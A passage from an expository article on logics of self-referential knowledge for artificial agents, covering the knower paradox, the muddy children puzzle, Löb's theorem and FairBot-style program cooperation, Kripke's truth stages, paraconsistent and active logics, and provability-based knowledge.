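| The actual one | Ann, Ben and Cara |
| One that Ann cannot rule out | Ben and Cara |
| One that Ben could not rule out if Ann were clean | Cara |
| One that Cara could not rule out if Ann and Ben were clean | nobody |

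So Ann did not know that Ben knew that Cara knew that somebody was muddy. The father's statement eliminates the last row. If only Cara were muddy, she would see two clean faces and now know that she was muddy, so the first silence eliminates the third row. If only Ben and Cara were muddy, after the first silence each would know that they were muddy, so the second silence eliminates the second row. Only the actual situation remains, so Ann knows that she is muddy. Ben and Cara reason the same way.

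If the children can reason only two levels deep, Ann can think about what Ben knows about the mud, but not about what Ben knows about Cara's knowledge. She cannot work out what Ben would have learned from Cara's silence, so she learns nothing from Ben's silence, and all three stay silent however often their father asks. Three levels are enough for three muddy children but not for four, and Bolander accepts this limitation.

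The puzzle is evidence against a fixed limit on depth, not against a ban on self-reference. A modal language with no such limit can express as many levels as any given number of children requires. With C, the agent can record the effect of the father's statement in one sentence and derive as many levels as it needs.

### Why this self-reference is safe

In the equivalence for C, no negation applies to the C on the right-hand side, so C occurs only positively, meaning under an even number of negations. The modal mu-calculus, an extension of propositional modal logic, allows a sentence to be defined in terms of itself exactly when it occurs only positively in its definition.

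The muddy children illustrate why this works. Each child is muddy or clean, so there are eight possible situations. Let φ be "somebody is muddy", and consider the time before the father speaks. We start by supposing that C is true in all eight situations and then calculate where E(φ ∧ C) is true, putting the result back in for C each time:

| Round | Where C is true | Number of situations |
|---|---|---|
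| Start | everywhere | 8 |
| 1 | where at least two children are muddy | 4 |
| 2 | where all three are muddy | 1 |
| 3 | nowhere | 0 |

After that nothing changes. Before the father speaks, φ is not common knowledge in any situation, even though everyone knows it in four of them. His statement excludes the situation without mud. φ is true in all seven that remain, so C stays true in all of them from the start.

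The calculation must stop because C occurs positively. If C is true in fewer situations, E(φ ∧ C) cannot be true in more, so each round can only remove situations, and there are only finitely many to remove. With infinitely many situations, the calculation may have to continue past every finite round. The result is the largest solution of the equivalence, which excludes the unwanted solution 0 = 1 whenever φ is common knowledge.

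For the knower sentence, X ↔ ¬KX, the same procedure alternates forever between making X true everywhere and making it true nowhere. If X is true everywhere, the agent knows it, so ¬KX is true nowhere. If X is true nowhere, the agent does not know it, so ¬KX is true everywhere.

In Bolander's predicate language, a negation in front of a quotation could turn an apparently positive sentence into a paradox. The mu-calculus has no quotations, so every negation is visible. It is also decidable, which is one of the main attractions of propositional modal logic. But it has no quantifier over beliefs, so an agent using it still cannot say "Some of my beliefs are false."

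### Programs that read each other's code

Self-reference can also help two programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would be better off if they both cooperated.

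In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players are programs that can read each other's code before they choose. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a single extra comment in the other's code would make it defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a less fragile program, FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. The diagonal lemma allows FairBot's definition to refer to FairBot.

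When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each seems to wait for the other, so one would expect both to defect. Critch put a version of this question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first. In fact both cooperate. Let F be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let PF again mean that there is a proof of F. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument in this way:

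| Line | Sentence | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PF → F | If there is a proof of F, FairBot finds it and cooperates. |
| 2 | F | Löb's theorem, from 1 |
| 3 | Both copies cooperate. | Peano arithmetic proves only truths about what programs do. |

Löb's theorem applies because Peano arithmetic can verify how FairBot's code works and so can prove line 1. An axiom of the same form caused trouble for the truck because a proof cannot change a tunnel's height, but a proof of F does make FairBot cooperate. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided Peano arithmetic proves only truths about the programs.

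F amounts to "There is a proof of this sentence", in which the self-reference is positive. But the proof of Löb's theorem also needs the sentence λ, "If there is a proof of this sentence, then F." The mu-calculus would exclude λ because its self-reference is in the if-clause, which counts as a negation. Replacing "there is a proof of" with "is true" would make λ a case of Curry's paradox. But λ does no harm in arithmetic, where Pλ → λ is not an axiom. An agent may therefore gain something from sentences that resemble the paradoxical ones, if it does not apply A1 to them.

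### Programs with limited time

FairBot may search forever, because proofs can be any length. Critch therefore considers a version that stops after checking every proof of at most k characters. Let F(k) mean that two copies of this version cooperate. The code again guarantees that if F(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then F(k) is true. But Löb's theorem no longer settles whether the copies cooperate, because a proof of F(k) might exist but be too long for them to find.

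Critch proves a bounded version of the theorem, which shows that the copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. His proof follows Löb's, using a sentence that amounts to "If this sentence has a sufficiently short proof, then F(k)", and tracks the length of each step. A proof that covers all values of k has a fixed length, and applying it to one value adds about log k characters, the length of k written out. The system must also prove that some of its own proofs exist, which takes more characters. If that number grows slowly enough, a large k leaves room for the whole proof. The result also holds for two different programs if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and searches somewhat longer when its opponent is longer.

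Critch leaves the proof system general and makes assumptions about its efficiency. For example, he expects the work needed to verify a proof inside the system to be roughly proportional to the proof's length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaces these assumptions with proofs for one system, Peano arithmetic with two added symbols for the actions. It does without abbreviations, which Critch allowed, and shows that the work needed is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length. This bound is much weaker than proportionality, but it is sufficient because the argument only requires verifying proofs whose length is at most a power of the logarithm of k. Even the sixteenth power of such a length is small compared with a large k. The proof assistant Lean has checked the whole argument.

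Neither result establishes how large k has to be. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests tabulating the smallest sufficient k for simple programs. Without a usable bound, the theorem shows that limited programs can cooperate this way, but not that a practical program would have time to.

Duclaux and colleagues also describe a program that resembles the knower sentence. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it does not. Such a proof would make its own conclusion false, so a sound system has none. The program therefore defects against itself, but no proof of at most k characters shows this. A longer proof can show it by checking every candidate proof of at most k characters, so a program with a larger limit can prove it, just as Mr Y can know what Mr X cannot.

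Limited programs generally have difficulty proving that a search fails. Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, including each program's game against itself. The other nine outcomes depend on whether one program can prove, within its limit, a fact that holds only because another program's search fails.

Löb's theorem can also make a program defect when its designer would not want it to. Suppose a program defects if it can prove "If I cooperate, my opponent defects." By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it defects against every opponent once k is large enough, even one that always cooperates. This happens because a proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional, whose if-clause would be false. The program would then defect, which makes the proof's conclusion true. In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell had given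 the example of this program cooperating with an opponent that always cooperates, as one would expect it to.

Programs can cooperate without such proofs. Levine describes programs that simulate their opponent and respond to what it does. With a small probability they act without simulating, so two of them do not simulate each other forever. This achieves some of the same cooperation without a self-referential sentence, but FairBot's method shows what an agent can infer from the code alone.

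How much of this an agent loses depends on the restriction. FairBot's argument needs arithmetic and codes for programs and proofs, but none of the principles about K, because P is a formula of arithmetic. The argument therefore still works if a designer withholds those principles from self-referential sentences. Propositional modal logic alone cannot express the argument because it has no names for programs or proofs.

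## Changing the logic so that self-reference is harmless

If an agent keeps every self-referential sentence and applies its principles of knowledge to all of them, it cannot reason classically, because Montague's proof then yields a contradiction. It needs a logic in which some step of the proof is invalid. One such logic lets sentences be neither true nor false, and another lets them be both. In active logic, the agent may instead reach a contradiction, but it withdraws the contradictory beliefs as it continues reasoning.

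Most of this work began with truth and the liar sentence. Graham Priest argues that paradoxes of the same kind should have the same kind of solution, so a logic that handles the liar should also handle the knower. Philosophers dispute whether all these paradoxes have the same structure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. *Non-Classical Knowledge* (Jerzak, 2017) adds the practical argument that a single change of logic covers truth, knowledge and necessity, whereas in classical logic one has to decide separately which principle to give up for each.

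### Kripke's stages

Kripke's theory of truth uses strong Kleene logic, in which a sentence is true, false or has no value. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves a sentence without a value as it is. The table gives "and" and "or", for which the order of φ and ψ does not matter:

| φ | ψ | φ ∧ ψ | φ ∨ ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | none | none | true |
| true | false | false | true |
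| none | none | none | none |
| none | false | false | none |
| false | false | false | false |

We can read "none" as "not settled yet". If φ is true, φ ∨ ψ is true however ψ turns out, so φ ∨ ψ already has the value true. "For all x" works like a long conjunction and "there is an x" like a long disjunction. The ordinary conditional φ → ψ is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ.

Kripke uses these tables to build up a predicate True in stages. At stage 0, True⌜φ⌝ has no value for any φ. At each later stage, True⌜φ⌝ gets the value that φ had at the stage before. Let ℓ be the liar sentence, ¬True⌜ℓ⌝, and let the black block be on the floor:

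| Stage | On(black, floor) | True⌜On(black, floor)⌝ | True⌜True⌜On(black, floor)⌝⌝ | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | none | none | none |
| 1 | true | true | none | none |
| 2 | true | true | true | none |
| 3 | true | true | true | none |

The liar sentence ℓ can get a value only if True⌜ℓ⌝ has one, and True⌜ℓ⌝ can get one only if ℓ had one at the stage before. Since ℓ starts without a value, it never gets one. The harmless "This sentence is true" also never gets a value, for the same reason.

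A sentence never loses a value it has received, because filling in a missing value in the tables never turns true into false or false into true. Some sentences, such as "Every sentence in the series On(black, floor), True⌜On(black, floor)⌝, and so on, is true", get a value only after all the finite stages. But the process must end, because the language has a fixed set of sentences and eventually none are left to which a stage can add a value. At the end, which Kripke calls a fixed point, φ and True⌜φ⌝ always have the same value or both have none.

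The statements of Nixon and Jones now cause no difficulty, even though no pair of fixed levels exists for them. In the harmless case, where Jones has said something else that is false, Nixon's claim about Jones becomes false at stage 1. Most of Nixon's statements are then false, so Jones's claim about Nixon becomes true at stage 2. In the paradoxical case, neither claim ever becomes true or false.

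Bolander's consistency proofs use the same stages to find a classical model for a restricted set of sentences. Kripke instead accepts that some sentences have no truth value, so that True can be applied to every sentence of the language that contains it.

### From truth to knowledge

For knowledge, the rule for moving from one stage to the next has to change. If φ was true at the last stage, True⌜φ⌝ becomes true, but that alone should not make Kφ true, since the agent may be unaware of φ. Horsten (1998), in *A Kripkean Approach to Unknowability and Truth*, applies the stages to a predicate for what is knowable. He finds it hard to see how the stages could add much to the sentences that count as knowable, but they can add to those that count as unknowable.

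Jerzak extends the possible-worlds account of K to sentences without a truth value. Kφ is false if φ is false in some world the agent cannot rule out. If φ is false in none of these worlds but lacks a truth value in some, Kφ also lacks one. This K combines an operator with a truth predicate, and Perlis derived a contradiction from that combination.

Consider again the robot that cannot tell whether the striped block is on the white one or on the floor. K On(striped, white) is false in both worlds, so test sentence (1) is true at stage 1 and the robot knows it at stage 2. The knower sentence β never gets a value in either world, for the same reason as the liar. But some sentences that refer to themselves do get one. Let τ be "The striped block is on the white block, and I do not know this sentence":

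| Stage | τ if the block is on the white one | τ if the block is on the floor | Kτ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | false | none |
| 1 | true | false | false |

In the world where the block is on the floor, the first half of τ is false, so τ is false regardless of its self-referential second half. The robot therefore does not know τ, which also settles whether τ is true in the other world. The facts determine τ's truth value in this logic, whereas a classical logic with restricted principles would have to exclude τ or find a special reason to admit it.

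The ordinary conditional is too weak to state the principles of knowledge in this logic. Kβ and β both lack a value, so ¬Kβ ∨ β lacks one too, and A1 fails for β. Even β → β has no value. Jerzak therefore adopts a conditional that the philosopher Hartry Field devised for the liar. It starts without a value and is reevaluated in rounds. Each round first runs Kripke's stages to the end, then makes φ → ψ true if φ's value is no higher than ψ's and false otherwise, counting "no value" as between false and true. If a conditional never settles, it has no value in the end.

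With this conditional, A1 is true for every sentence, because the actual world is among those the agent cannot rule out, so Kφ never has a higher value than φ. A1 is true in every world, so the agent knows it, which is A2. A4 still holds as a rule that lets the agent infer Kψ from K(φ → ψ) and Kφ. In the robot's two-world model, Kφ has the same value in both worlds, so A6 and A7 also hold for every φ, and the robot has perfect introspection.

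Montague's proof nevertheless fails, because its third line does not follow from the first two:

| Line | Sentence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | β → ¬Kβ | true |
| 2 | Kβ → β | true |
| 3 | ¬Kβ | none |

In classical logic, an assumption that leads to a contradiction is false. Here Kβ leads to a contradiction, but neither it nor its negation has a truth value. Proof by contradiction remains valid for all sentences that have a truth value, including those about blocks and numbers, so the robot can reason about them as before.

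A3 and A5 hold only in part. The agent knows all of arithmetic, but it no longer knows every law of logic for sentences that contain K. For example, it does not know β ∨ ¬β. A5 is the claim that the agent never knows both a sentence and its negation, and its instance for β has no truth value.

### How far the result applies to a program

One could reply that the paradox requires no new logic, because one can know that a sentence is true without knowing the fact it states. Jerzak gives the example of someone who hears a trusted scientist say "Quarks are spin-1/2 particles" and does not understand it. She knows that the sentence is true but does not know that quarks are spin-1/2 particles. Perhaps the agent likewise knows that β is true without knowing the fact it states. But the distinction depends on her not understanding the sentence. Someone who reads "You do not know the first starred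 sentence on this page", next to the only star on the page, understands every word and can see which sentence it is about.

The case is somewhat weaker when sentences are referred to by codes. If the code of 1 + 1 = 3 were 587, the instance of A1 for this sentence would be K(587) → 1 + 1 = 3. Thinking about knowledge isn't enough to see that this is true, because one also has to know what 587 stands for. Jerzak concludes that A2 is doubtful for people who reason with codes, and that his solution fits natural language better than mathematics. This objection is weaker for an artificial agent, which can work out its own codes.

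A more serious problem is that Jerzak's model describes an agent no one can build. The agent knows every arithmetical truth, because these truths hold in every possible world, but by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem no program can list them all. The model shows that the principles are consistent, but not that a program can satisfy them.

The difficulty from Löb's theorem also returns if the agent is a program. By A2, the agent has K(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 in its knowledge base. If it also knows that it knows whatever it can prove, it can prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem its knowledge base is inconsistent. The change of logic doesn't help, because "there is a proof of 0 = 1" is a statement of arithmetic, where the logic is still classical. Jerzak notes that the contradiction does not arise if the agent fails to recognise which program determines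 its knowledge, but an agent that can read its own code would recognise it.

### Sentences that are both true and false

Priest's logic LP ("logic of paradox") has the same truth tables as strong Kleene logic, but the third value means "both true and false" instead of "neither". An agent may accept any sentence that is at least true, including one that is both. The knower sentence is both, and the agent accepts that it knows β and that it does not. When Montague's proof is written with the ordinary conditional, the agent accepts every line, including the contradiction at the end.

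The contradiction does no harm because it does not imply every sentence. If β is both true and false, while "The truck fits through the tunnel" is only false, the agent may accept β ∧ ¬β but not the claim about the truck.

The price is an inference that people use all the time. Suppose the robot accepts that the striped block is on A or on B, and that it is not on A. It should conclude that the block is on B. But LP has to allow for this case:

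| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| On(striped, A) | both |
| On(striped, B) | false |
| On(striped, A) ∨ On(striped, B) | both |
| ¬On(striped, A) | both |

Disjunctive syllogism, the inference from φ ∨ ψ and ¬φ to ψ, is invalid in LP. If φ is both true and false and ψ is only false, both premises are at least true and the conclusion is false. If LP kept this inference, any contradiction would imply every sentence, because φ implies φ ∨ ψ for any ψ, and φ ∨ ψ together with ¬φ would then imply ψ.

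Since φ → ψ is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ, the agent also loses modus ponens, the step from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. The truck could then accept the sign's text and its own height but be unable to conclude that it needs another road.

The two logics therefore fail in different places:

| | Neither (strong Kleene) | Both (LP) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts β ∨ ¬β | no | yes |
| It accepts β → β, with the ordinary conditional | no | yes |
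| A contradiction implies everything | yes | no |
| From "A or B" and "not A", it may infer "B" | yes | no |
| What it accepts about β | neither β nor ¬β | β and ¬β |

A designer can stipulate that sentences about blocks are never both true and false. The inference about A and B is then safe, and so are inferences about whether the robot knows such facts. This stipulation is reasonable if contradictions come only from self-reference. It is less reasonable if the designer also wants to use LP to handle a camera and an arm sensor that disagree about where a block is, because a sentence about blocks may then be both true and false.

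### Curry's sentence

An agent that tolerates contradictions is still not safe from a version of Curry's paradox that leads directly to an absurd conclusion. Let κ be the sentence "If I know this, then 1 = 0":

| Line | Sentence | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | κ ↔ (Kκ → 1 = 0) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | Kκ | assumption |
| 3 | κ | A1, from 2 |
| 4 | Kκ → 1 = 0 | from 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 1 = 0 | modus ponens, from 2 and 4 |
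| 6 | Kκ → 1 = 0 | lines 2 to 5, without the assumption |
| 7 | κ | from 1 and 6 |
| 8 | Kκ | The agent can go through lines 1 to 7 itself. |
| 9 | 1 = 0 | modus ponens, from 6 and 8 |

The agent can prove that 1 = 0 without any line of the proof having the form "φ and not φ", so a logic in which contradictions don't imply everything does not prevent this.

LP with its ordinary conditional blocks this proof at line 5, but only because modus ponens fails for that conditional. Kκ → 1 = 0 is then equivalent to ¬Kκ, so κ is a knower sentence and is both true and false. If the designer gives LP a stronger conditional so that the truck can apply the sign, line 5 is valid again, and the designer has to reject something else in the proof.

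Field's conditional allows modus ponens but not the step to line 6, because an assumption may lead to 1 = 0 without the corresponding conditional being true. Jerzak explains that the value of the version of the sentence about truth keeps changing, and the same happens with κ. After the first round κ is false, because Kκ has no value and "none" ranks higher than false. After the second round κ is true, because Kκ is now false. κ keeps alternating, so it ends up with no value.

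Another option is to change the structural rules, which govern how premises combine in any proof, whatever words they contain. The proof uses the assumption Kκ twice, in lines 3 and 5. Without the rule of contraction, the agent cannot count these two uses as one, so it gets only "if Kκ, then if Kκ, then 1 = 0". Contraction-free logics suit reasoning about resources that get used up, such as a coin that can buy one coffee but not two. But a robot does not use up the fact that the black block is on the floor by reasoning with it, so it is hard to see why its knowledge should obey such a logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions logics in which one cannot always chain two valid inferences together, and others in which φ does not always follow from φ.

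In *Paradoxes versus Contradictions in Logic of Sentential Operators*, Walicki (2024) keeps two truth values and distinguishes paradoxes from ordinary contradictions. In his logic, a contradiction still implies everything, but a paradox does not. Theories that are consistent in classical logic keep their classical meaning, so an agent would notice the difference only when its theory is classically inconsistent.

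### Reasoning that takes time

Active logic describes the reasoning itself, whereas all these other logics describe what follows from a knowledge base, however long it takes to derive. As Brody, Cox and Perlis (2014) explain in *Incorporating Elements of a Processual Self into Active Logic*, the agent makes one inference at a time and records the step at which it acquired each belief. It can refer to the current step as "now". A belief carries over to later steps unless the agent withdraws it, and the designer has to specify what the agent does when it finds a contradiction.

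For example, an agent of this kind might handle the knower sentence as follows, with β meaning "I do not now know this sentence":

| Step | What the agent does | What it then holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It looks for β, does not find it, and records this. | ¬Kβ |
| 2 | It infers β. | ¬Kβ, β |
| 3 | It finds β among its beliefs and records this. | ¬Kβ, β, Kβ |
| 4 | It notices the contradiction and withdraws all three. | nothing about β |

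The contradiction exists for only one step, so the agent has little time to infer anything absurd from it. But after step 4 the agent is back where it started, and it will repeat the cycle forever unless it remembers what happened and leaves β alone. In the revision theory of truth, the liar sentence similarly changes its truth value at every stage.

The time stamps remove some paradoxes. "I do not know this sentence at step 1" is true if the agent has not derived it by then, and the agent can know it from step 2 on without contradiction. "I never know this sentence" is harder because it covers every step.

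Brody and colleagues leave open whether their system can form a sentence like the liar or could interpret one coherently. Their agent can examine its own reasoning. In one example, it looks through its history and finds that whenever it held P → Q and P, it eventually added Q. It concludes that it follows modus ponens, and would withdraw this conclusion if it found a counterexample. It then derives the rule that P → Q and ¬Q give ¬P, by assuming P and reaching a contradiction. To allow this, the designer lets contradictions refute assumptions, so the agent again has the step that leads to trouble in Montague's proof.

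Unlike LP, active logic is also useful when two sensors disagree, because the agent can withdraw one report and keep the other. But the designer loses the guarantee Bolander wanted, that the agent never reaches a contradiction. An active logic agent may reach many, and it could act on one before it notices. After withdrawing the contradictory beliefs, it must also find and withdraw whatever it inferred from them.

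### The restored paradox

Kripke's solution has a gap that it cannot describe in its own terms. The knower sentence lacks a value, but the agent cannot say so. It cannot use ¬True⌜β⌝, because this lacks a value too. Suppose the designer therefore adds a predicate None(x), "x has no value", which is always either true or false. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence θ that amounts to "I do not know this sentence, or it has no value":

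θ ↔ (¬Kθ ∨ None⌜θ⌝).

θ says nothing about blocks, so it has the same value in every world the agent considers possible. If it has no value, its second half is true, so θ is true. If it is true, the agent knows it and it has a value, so both halves are false. If it is false, the agent does not know it, so the first half is true. No value is possible for θ, and the paradox is back. Philosophers call this the revenge problem.

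The designer can state that β has no value, but only in a language outside the agent's own. Kripke recognised this: "The ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us." Bolander notes that proposals that let a sentence's truth depend on context face a similar paradox once the language can refer freely to contexts.

LP seems to do better, since the agent can say that β is both true and false, True⌜β⌝ ∧ True⌜¬β⌝. But it cannot say that a sentence is only true. It might assert ¬(On(striped, A) ∧ ¬On(striped, A)) to rule out that On(striped, A) is both, but this formula holds in LP even if On(striped, A) is both. This loss matters because the robot needs that information to know when it may infer "B" from "A or B" and "not A". Adding a predicate for "only true" would bring back the paradox through the sentence "This sentence is not only true".

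Field replies by using his conditional to define "determinately φ" as φ ∧ ¬(φ → ¬φ). The conditional β → ¬β is true because neither side has a value. "Determinately β" is therefore false, and the agent can assert that β is not determinately true. It can also assert that ¬β is not determinately true, and together these assertions come close to saying that β has no value.

A new sentence, "This sentence is not determinately true", again ends up without a value. To describe it, the agent must call it not determinately determinately true, and the next such sentence needs a third "determinately". The series is endless, like Tarski's levels, but the agent can define each member with the same conditional, without adding a new predicate each time. Other logicians respond by allowing unlimited truth values, so that a new value is available for every new sentence of this kind.

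A designer may also fairly argue that a robot has no need to describe the status of β. But an agent that reasons about another agent's knowledge may need to explain why that agent does not answer a question, and "It does not know" is not always the right explanation.

### What the agent can say about itself

For the strong Kleene logic entries, the conditional in (5) is Field's. B works like K, except that the agent might not consider the actual world possible.

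| Sentence | Strong Kleene | LP | Active logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) I do not know that the striped block is on the white block. | yes | yes | as of a given step |
| (2) I know nothing about the striped block. | yes, for plain facts | yes, for plain facts | as of a given step |
| (3) Some of my beliefs are false. | true or without a value | always accepted | about earlier beliefs |
| (4) I have no contradictory beliefs. | never true | accepted together with its negation, at best | about earlier beliefs |
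| (5) Everything I know is true. | yes, as one sentence | accepted together with its negation | until it finds a counterexample |
| (6) I do not know this sentence. | neither accepted nor denied | both accepted and denied | accepted, then withdrawn |

The agent can write down all six sentences, and (1) and (2) work as they should because they concern plain facts. The unrepaired form of (2) is now false instead of paradoxical, because the agent knows that the striped block either is or is not on the floor, and one false instance makes a general statement false.

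Sentences (3) and (4) fare worse because they cover all sentences, including the liar sentence ℓ. In strong Kleene logic, neither the claim that the agent believes ℓ nor the claim that it believes ¬ℓ has a truth value, so the claim that it does not believe both has none either. Sentence (4) is therefore never true, however careful the agent is. For the same reason, (3) is never false, and it has no truth value if all the agent's other beliefs are true.

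In LP, the liar sentence always leads the agent to accept that some of its beliefs are false, even if it has never made a mistake about a block, so accepting this does not show modesty. The agent also accepts both that everything it knows is true and that something it knows is not true, so a user learns little from either statement.

The best result is for (5). With Field's conditional, "Everything I know is true" holds as a single sentence about all the agent's knowledge, which neither levels nor Bolander's restrictions allow. To say something equally useful with (4), the agent has to limit it to regular beliefs by adding Bolander's condition Reg(x). The restricted statement is true if those beliefs are consistent, but the agent could already make it in classical logic.

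## Keeping classical logic and weakening what the agent assumes about itself

An agent can keep classical logic and all its self-referential sentences if it drops or weakens one of its principles of knowledge for all sentences. Montague's proof uses A1 to A4, so dropping any one of them blocks it. Arithmetic already provides such an agent, and its principles follow from what a proof is, so nobody has to choose them.

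### Knowledge as provability

Take Peano arithmetic as the knowledge base and read Kφ as Pφ, the statement that φ has a proof from that knowledge base. The designer can add axioms about blocks, and P then covers proofs that use them too. If all the axioms are true, five of the seven principles hold:

| Principle | Holds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | Whatever follows from true axioms is true. |
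| A2 | no | By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove Pφ → φ only if it can prove φ. |
| A3 | yes | Peano arithmetic contains basic arithmetic and the laws of logic. |
| A4 | yes | Proofs of φ → ψ and of φ can be joined into a proof of ψ. |
| A5 | yes | φ and ¬φ are never both true. |
| A6 | yes | If φ has a proof, the agent can check it and prove that it exists. |
| A7 | no | The agent can never prove that a sentence has no proof. |

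Löb's theorem also explains why A7 fails. If the agent could prove ¬Pφ, it could also prove Pφ → φ, because a conditional with a false if-clause is true. By Löb's theorem it could then prove φ, and therefore Pφ, which contradicts ¬Pφ. So a consistent agent can never prove ¬Pφ, and A7 fails for every sentence the agent cannot prove.

The knower sentence β now amounts to "This sentence has no proof", the sentence Gödel used in his first incompleteness theorem. The first half of Montague's proof is correct and shows that β is true and unprovable. The second half fails at its second line, K(Kβ → β), which now means that the agent can prove Pβ → β. The agent cannot prove this because it cannot prove β.

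This agent is truthful but cannot know that it is. Every instance of A5 implies that the knowledge base is consistent, which the agent cannot prove and so cannot know.

It also can't handle test sentence (1), "I do not know that the striped block is on the white block", which every earlier remedy could. The sentence ¬P On(striped, white) is true, but the robot can never derive it. A separate program could search the knowledge base and add the sentence as a new axiom. But P would still describe proofs from the old axioms, so the robot would only learn that it had not previously known where the block was.

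### Ignorance or introspection

The loss of sentence (1) does not depend on reading K as provability. Suppose an agent satisfies A1 and knows A3, A4 and A6, meaning that every instance of these three is among the things it knows. Let q be On(striped, white), and suppose that the agent also knows ¬Kq. It can then reason as follows:

- If I knew β, then by A6 I would know Kβ.
- Kβ is equivalent to ¬β, so I would know both β and ¬β.
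- Everything follows from a contradiction, so I would know q.
- I do not know q, so I do not know β.
- That is what β states, so β is true.

The agent has derived β from things it knows, so it knows β. But by A1, β is true, which means the agent does not know β. This contradiction shows that such an agent can never know that it does not know something.

This affects Alexander and Pedersen's agent, which has A1 but not A2. The same argument, applied to their sentence "I know this sentence to be false", shows that if the agent also knows A6, it can never know that it does not know something. Without A6 the argument fails, and the designer can consistently add ¬Kq to what the agent knows. The robot that moves blocks needs to know what it does not know, but it rarely needs to know that it knows something. Its designer should therefore give up A6 as well as A2.

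### What remains true when the agent learns

The consistency proof by Alexander and Pedersen also shows why the agent cannot know that it is truthful. Let U be a theory with A3, A4 and the equivalence p ↔ K¬p, but without A1, and let the agent know exactly what follows from U. If p is false, the equivalence holds only if the agent does not know ¬p, so U must not imply ¬p.

To see that it does not, consider a second agent that accepts every sentence, in a world where p is true. Everything in U holds for this agent too. K¬p, A3 and A4 hold because the agent accepts every sentence. Since U is compatible with p, it does not imply ¬p. So all of U is true of the first agent, and everything the first agent knows follows from U, which gives A1. But nothing the first agent knows rules out that it is the second agent.

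Adding a further principle to U might bring the paradox back. Alexander and Pedersen call a principle generic if it remains true of an agent whatever sentences the agent adds to its theory. They prove that any generic principles can be added to U without a contradiction, which avoids having to test them one at a time.

A3 and A4 are generic. A6 is not, because an agent could add φ to its theory without adding Kφ. But A3, A4 and A6 together remain true if the agent always adds Kφ along with φ, and this is enough for the consistency proof. A1 and A7 are not generic even in this weaker sense. If A1 were, it could be added to U, the agent would know it, and the paradox would return.

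Perlis wanted an agent's rules about itself to still hold when the agent adds ordinary beliefs. A3, A4 and A6 meet this standard. A1 does not, because a single false addition to the agent's theory makes A1 false. An agent that adopts A1 as a standing rule is therefore also making a claim about everything it will ever learn.

### Knowing which program one is

An agent that knows it is truthful also cannot know its own program. To make this precise, take arithmetic with an operator K that can govern formulas with number variables, such as K(x is prime). The agent satisfies A1, A4 and A6, knows logic and arithmetic, and knows all these principles, so A2 holds as well. Let W_e be the set of numbers that program number e prints. The logician William Reinhardt expressed the thought "I am a machine" by the schema

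K∃e∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e),

with one axiom for each formula φ(x). The agent knows that some program prints exactly those numbers x for which it knows φ(x). Reinhardt conjectured that this is consistent with the agent's other principles, and the logician Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000.

The position of ∃e matters. Let φ(x) be "program x never prints the number x", and let e be a program that prints exactly the numbers x for which the agent knows φ(x). If e printed e, the agent would know that e never prints e, and by A1 that would be true, which is a contradiction. So e never prints e. But the agent does not know this, because if the agent knew this, e would print e.

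The agent can follow this argument because it knows A1. As long as it does not know which program e is, it learns only that there is some true sentence of this form that it does not know. If it knew the number e, it would have proved the sentence it is supposed not to know.

Samuel Alexander showed in 2014 that a machine can know its own code if it does not know that it is truthful. Everything his machine knows is true, so A1 holds for it, but the machine does not know A1. The argument about e is still correct, but the machine cannot carry it out. Alexander and Pedersen note that they use the same technique for the knower.

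An agent can know that it is truthful or know exactly which machine it is, but not both. If it knows that it is truthful, it can still know that it is some machine. An artificial agent can usually read its own code, so its designer will often have to give up the agent's knowledge that it is truthful.

### Splitting knowledge into belief and truth

Instead of dropping A2, the designer can divide knowledge into parts that obey different principles. Perlis defines knowledge as true belief, where belief means provability. He needs a predicate True that does not bring back the liar, and obtains one by changing Tarski's principle to

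True⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ*,

where φ* is φ with every part of the form ¬True⌜ψ⌝ replaced by True⌜¬ψ⌝. If φ does not contain True, φ* is just φ, so the predicate works normally for sentences about blocks. The liar sentence ℓ is ¬True⌜ℓ⌝, so ℓ* is True⌜¬ℓ⌝. The schema therefore says that ℓ is true exactly if its negation is. In Perlis's theory neither is true.

Solomon Feferman's theory of truth, KF, treats the liar in much the same way. It describes the end of Kripke's stages in classical logic, so when a sentence has no value there, neither the sentence nor its negation is true. KF also has the principle that "φ is not true" is true if and only if ¬φ is true. With the added axiom that a sentence and its negation are never both true, KF proves ℓ and also proves that ℓ is not true.

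With Bφ for "the agent can prove φ", Perlis defines Kφ as Bφ ∧ True⌜φ⌝. Applied to the knower sentence, this gives:

| Line | Sentence | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | β ↔ ¬Kβ | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | Kβ → β | Whatever is true, in Perlis's sense, holds. |
| 3 | ¬Kβ | logic, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | β | logic, from 1 and 3 |
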